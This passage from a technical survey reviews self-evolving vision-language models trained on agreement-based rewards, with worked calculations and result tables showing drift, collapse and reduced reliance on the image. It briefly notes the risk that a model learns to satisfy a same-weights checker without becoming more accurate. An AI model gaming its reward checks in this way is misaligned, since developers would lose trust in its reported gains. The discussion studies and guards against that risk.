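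Other teams found smaller gains. In a comparison in *When Models Judge Themselves* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), EvoLMM raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's average on five maths tests from 34.6% to 35.2%. (Wu and Shi's team is not the one behind VISCO or the one that compared self-verification with voting.) *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of only 0.2 to 0.3 points over ten benchmarks for three sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL. As with R3V, all of these scores are for first answers and do not measure self-correction.

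### How agreement can strengthen a wrong answer

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how such a loop can drift. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5 (wrong), 0.3 (right) and 0.2 (wrong). An answer's reward is its own probability, since that is how often another sample will match it. Each training round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(2 × that probability), then rescales the three to add up to 1. An update takes this form when training maximises a reward but also penalises any move away from the current model. The factor of 2 sets how strongly each round changes the probabilities.

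In the first round, the three products are 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, 0.3 × e^0.6 = 0.55 and 0.2 × e^0.4 = 0.30. Dividing each by their sum, 2.20, gives the second row of the table.

| Round | Leading answer (wrong) | Right answer | Third answer (wrong) | Chance that two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
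| 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Agreement rises in every round while the right answer becomes less likely. If the right answer's probability had started at 0.5, it would have climbed to 0.93 with identical agreement figures, so a developer who saw only the reward could not tell the two cases apart.

The calculation also suggests that agreement training can make a single answer about as accurate as majority voting was before training, because it pushes the model towards the answer it already gives most often to each question. This saves computation, since the model no longer needs to answer several times, but it does not improve the model's ability to find errors.

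In real training, what a model learns from one question can change its answer to another. On a batch of geometry questions, Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model's most frequent answer was right only 36% of the time. After training with their own method, which uses both agreement among answers and a judge, it was right 49% of the time. The calculation does not allow for this improvement in the most frequent answers.

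### Training runs that got worse

Wrong labels are common in these loops. When Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 model-written questions, 24% of the majority-vote labels were wrong. They also cite results for VisPlay, a method similar to EvoLMM, in which label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. Some of that decline may reflect harder questions, because VisPlay's proposer also gets a higher reward when the solver is unsure.

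Wu and colleagues tested a majority-vote reward on maths questions written by people, with the answers withheld. This removes the risk of bad questions, but some models still got worse. On MathVision, Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 12.8% to 9.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.0% to 51.7%. Both also lost accuracy on DynaMath, which varies the details of each problem. Qwen2-VL-2B's loss on MathVision is only about ten of the 304 problems tested, but its fall from 6.8% to 4.2% on DynaMath's 5,010 problems is harder to attribute to chance. Other models improved, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which rose from 38.6% to 40.2% on MathVision.

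The models' answers also became less varied, as the calculation would predict. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced at least one right answer in ten attempts on 66% of MathVision problems. Training with the majority-vote reward lowered this to 58%, even though the accuracy of single answers rose. Training with the correct labels lowered it to 63%, so some of the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning, whatever the source of the reward. The further drop with the majority-vote reward matters for self-correction because a model cannot select or return to a right answer that it no longer produces.

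The clearest collapse appears in *RISE* (Xu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), where a model writes its own questions and learns from the majority answer among ten attempts. *RISE* compares slow alternation, in which each role trains for 20 steps before the other takes over, with fast alternation, which switches every five steps. It also tests a supervisor that screens questions and answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.17% on seven benchmarks.

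| Version (average accuracy, %) | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow alternation | 49.58 | 50.32 | 49.96 |
| Fast alternation | 50.43 | 50.42 | 44.85 |
| Fast alternation with supervisor | 50.64 | 51.65 | 51.71 |
| Full RISE method | 51.20 | 51.74 | 52.26 |

When the roles alternated quickly and there was no supervisor, the model's score rose at first, then fell more than three points below its starting level. By the later stages, fewer than 10% of the model's questions were both valid and correctly answered. With slow alternation, the model did not collapse within 60 steps, so alternating faster seems to have sped up both the learning and the decline.

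The proposer's reward helps explain the collapse. It is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree, which is meant to identify questions of medium difficulty. But a meaningless question can split the answers in the same way. If the proposer generates a question about which month of 2019 had the highest sales, and the chart shows only yearly totals, the solver can only guess. The proposer still receives a high reward, and the most common guess can become a training label. The questions also became less varied, with more on counting and maths and fewer on other skills.

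### Agreement that does not depend on the image

A solver can give consistent answers without relying much on the image. Asked what a skateboard is resting on, a model may answer "a ramp" five times because skateboards are often on ramps. Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026), in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, argue that rewarding agreement encourages this. Several of them also worked on EvoLMM, so they are criticising their own earlier method.

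EvoLMM's gains depended on the type of question. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0% on ScienceQA, but lowered it from 40.8% to 38.0% on OK-VQA, which asks questions about photographs that require outside knowledge. Accuracy also fell by 1.4 points on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. The reward can therefore improve a model's science answers while the model gets worse at reporting what a photograph contains.

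The losses on photographs may also partly reflect unfamiliar images, because EvoLMM trained on charts and diagrams. The loss on OK-VQA shrank to 1.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and became a small gain for the two larger ones. The researchers' main attention measurements compare the untrained model with one trained by their new method, not with EvoLMM, so they do not show directly that agreement training reduces attention to the image. That claim does fit the VisualSwap results, in which models often relied on their own text instead of a new image.

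### Judges that share the model's weights

One way to limit drift is to add a judge. Wu and colleagues use a copy of the starting model whose weights never change. It sees each solution and gives it a score s between 0 and 1, based on the answer, the reasoning and the use of the image. The agreement reward is then multiplied by

g(s) = 1 + 0.2σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2σ(0.40 − s)

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the five maths tests from 34.6% to 37.9% after training on geometry questions without labels. Majority voting reached 35.4% on the same questions, and training with the correct labels reached 37.7%. Qwen2-VL-2B, which had lost accuracy with majority voting, rose from 12.8% to 16.3% on MathVision.

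Agreement without the judge scored 25.2% on MathVision, and adding the judge raised this to 30.1%. The size of these gains is hard to explain from the published settings. With those settings, g is 0.94 for the worst possible solution and 1.03 for the best, so the judge can change the relative reward of two solutions by only about 10%. With eight attempts per question, that can break a tie between two answers but can never put a less frequent answer ahead of a more frequent one. Either small adjustments accumulate over 20 passes through the data, or the published settings differ slightly from those the researchers used.

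Freezing the judge stops it from drifting along with the model, but it still has the blind spots of the model that training started from. Wu and colleagues give an example involving a quadrilateral inside a square with sides of 9 feet. The quadrilateral's area is 45 square feet, but the model answered 36 both before and after training. They call such cases, where the majority and the judge favour the same wrong answer, an "incorrect consensus".

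The supervisor in RISE shares its weights with the current solver, so it changes during training. It checks whether a question makes sense and can be answered from the image, and whether the majority answer is acceptable. Xu and colleagues found that these checks prevented the collapse. The full method, which also gives the proposer a bonus for neglected skills, improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-8B by 4.0.

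A supervisor with the same weights as the solver may work because judging a question is often easier than answering it. A model can notice that a chart has no monthly figures even if it would misread one of the bars. But if it misreads the bar, it may well approve its own wrong answer. The experiments ran for only 60 steps, so they don't show whether such a supervisor would eventually drift as well.

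### Testing a description without the image

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model sees from how it reasons. The model first describes everything in the image that it needs to answer the question, then reasons and gives an answer. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and its own description, but not the image. If it reaches the right answer again, the description earns a reward.

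For the bar chart, a description that gives the bars as 60 and 70 leads to the answer 10 and earns the reward. A description that gives them as 40 and 70 leads to 30 and earns nothing, and one that only calls the picture a bar chart of sales also fails because it leaves out the values. The reward therefore encourages the model to write down what the image shows, whereas a lucky guess could earn a reward based on the final answer alone.

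However, Vision-SR1 relies on external labels, although its full title calls the model "self-rewarding". A program compares the answers from both passes with the known answers in a training set of about 47,000 labelled examples. Without those labels, the obvious substitute would be to check whether the two passes agree. A description with the bars at 40 and 70 would then pass, since both answers would be 30.

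Checking answers against the labels also misses some false descriptions. A description that wrongly gives the bars as 50 and 60 still leads to the correct answer of 10. Bad reasoning got into R3V's training data in the same way, by happening to reach the correct answer. The description could also include the answer itself. Li and colleagues report better visual reasoning and fewer hallucinations. Training took moderately longer, with twenty steps for a 7-billion-parameter model taking about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 for ordinary GRPO.

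### Rewards from known changes to an image

A developer can also change an image in a known way and check whether the model's answers change to match. In VISE, which Venkatraman and colleagues propose as a replacement for agreement rewards, the model names an object in a photograph and draws a box around it. A program then flips, crops or slightly rotates the photograph, and the model draws the box again. The program calculates where the first box should have moved and rewards the model for drawing the second box there. The program also blurs the inside of the first box, and the model earns a second reward if it judges the object visible before the blurring and not visible after it.

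VISE raised Qwen3-VL-2B's scores on all 12 question-answering benchmarks that the researchers tested, including by 4.2 points on ScienceQA and 0.5 on OK-VQA. For captions of COCO photographs, the model's score on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people, rose from 21.5 to 38.4. METEOR, another such measure, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4, so some of the CIDEr gain may come from a change in style. On two benchmarks that Venkatraman and colleagues did not use, Heakl and colleagues found that VISE lowered scores for all three model sizes they tested.

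VISE's reward depends only partly on information from outside the model. The program records how the image was moved, but it can't check whether the first box was in the right place. A model that marks the wrong vase in both versions of a photograph receives the full reward for consistency. Blurring the marked vase should expose the mistake, since the right vase is still visible, but the model itself judges what is visible. Neither reward requires a tight box, so a box around most of the image could score well on both.

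*EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing the model on the edit itself. One copy of the model writes a short program that edits an image, for example by rotating and mirroring it, along with four different settings. Running the program with each setting produces four edited images. Another copy sees the code and must either pick the image that matches a given setting or pick the setting that matches a given image. Running the code determines the right answer, so it does not depend on either copy's judgment.

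| Qwen3-VL-8B (average over eight benchmarks, %) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | 67.63 | 67.45 | 67.69 | – | – |
| EVE | 67.46 | 68.21 | 68.43 | 68.69 | 68.68 |

The untrained model averaged 66.48%. VisPlay, which relies on the model's own answers, made nearly all of its gain in the first round and then stalled but did not collapse. EVE kept improving until the fourth round. After three rounds it led VisPlay by only 0.7 points, and its score on MathVista fell from 79.3% to 77.8% in the third round.

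Correct labels were not enough to improve the model. When Heng and colleagues removed the rewards for varied and suitably difficult programs, the average on four of the benchmarks was 68.57% after three rounds, slightly below the untrained model's 68.79%. A loop can therefore fail because the model learns little from its questions, even if every answer is right.

In EVE, a program outside the model checks the answers, but it tests only the narrow skill of recognising edits. The program can confirm that it rotated a bar chart by 90 degrees without any information about what the bars show. Any improvement in reading charts therefore has to carry over from practice at recognising edits.

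### Answers calculated by programs

VQS, a method from Heakl and colleagues, ties the questions more closely to what the image shows. The model first turns an image into a structured record, such as a table of categories and values for a chart. Fixed, human-written programs then use the record to write a question and calculate its answer. The model also checks each fact that the program used, outputting yes or no. Further filters remove questions that the model can answer without the image and those it always or never gets right.

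People judged 94% of the answers that passed these checks to be right, compared with 76% for majority voting and 82% when a model judged the answers. The checks kept 76% of the questions, while majority voting kept 92%. After one round of training, the average over ten benchmarks rose by 3.2 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 2.3 for the 4-billion version and 2.4 for the 8-billion version. Two more rounds raised the smallest model's total gain to 3.4 and then 3.8 points.

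The programs do the arithmetic, but the model still supplies the facts. If it misreads the 2019 bar as 40, the program will correctly subtract 40 from 70 and produce the wrong answer, 30. Only the checker can catch this error, and it has the same weights as the model that misread the bar. The loop therefore gets outside input for the calculation but not for perception.

Errors in the records can make the solver worse. Before its own round of training, the model produced records that led to wrong answers 13% of the time, and training on the resulting questions lowered the solver's average from 59.2% to 58.0%. To improve the records, Heakl and colleagues sample four for each image and train the model on the one with the largest share of facts that the checker confirms. The model could learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate, so they compared its records with human annotations.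 Accuracy, measured by F1 score, rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams.

They also tested the checker on 247 facts that they had deliberately made false, and it rejected 244. But planted errors may again be easier to notice than the model's own. To look for shared mistakes, they had four other VLMs check the facts that the checker had accepted. At least two of the four rejected 8% of the chart values and 27% of the arrows in diagrams, but none of the claims that an object was present. Those VLMs can be wrong too, so the percentages are not error rates, but they suggest that the checker is least reliable on chart values and diagram arrows, where a single misreading can change the calculated answer.
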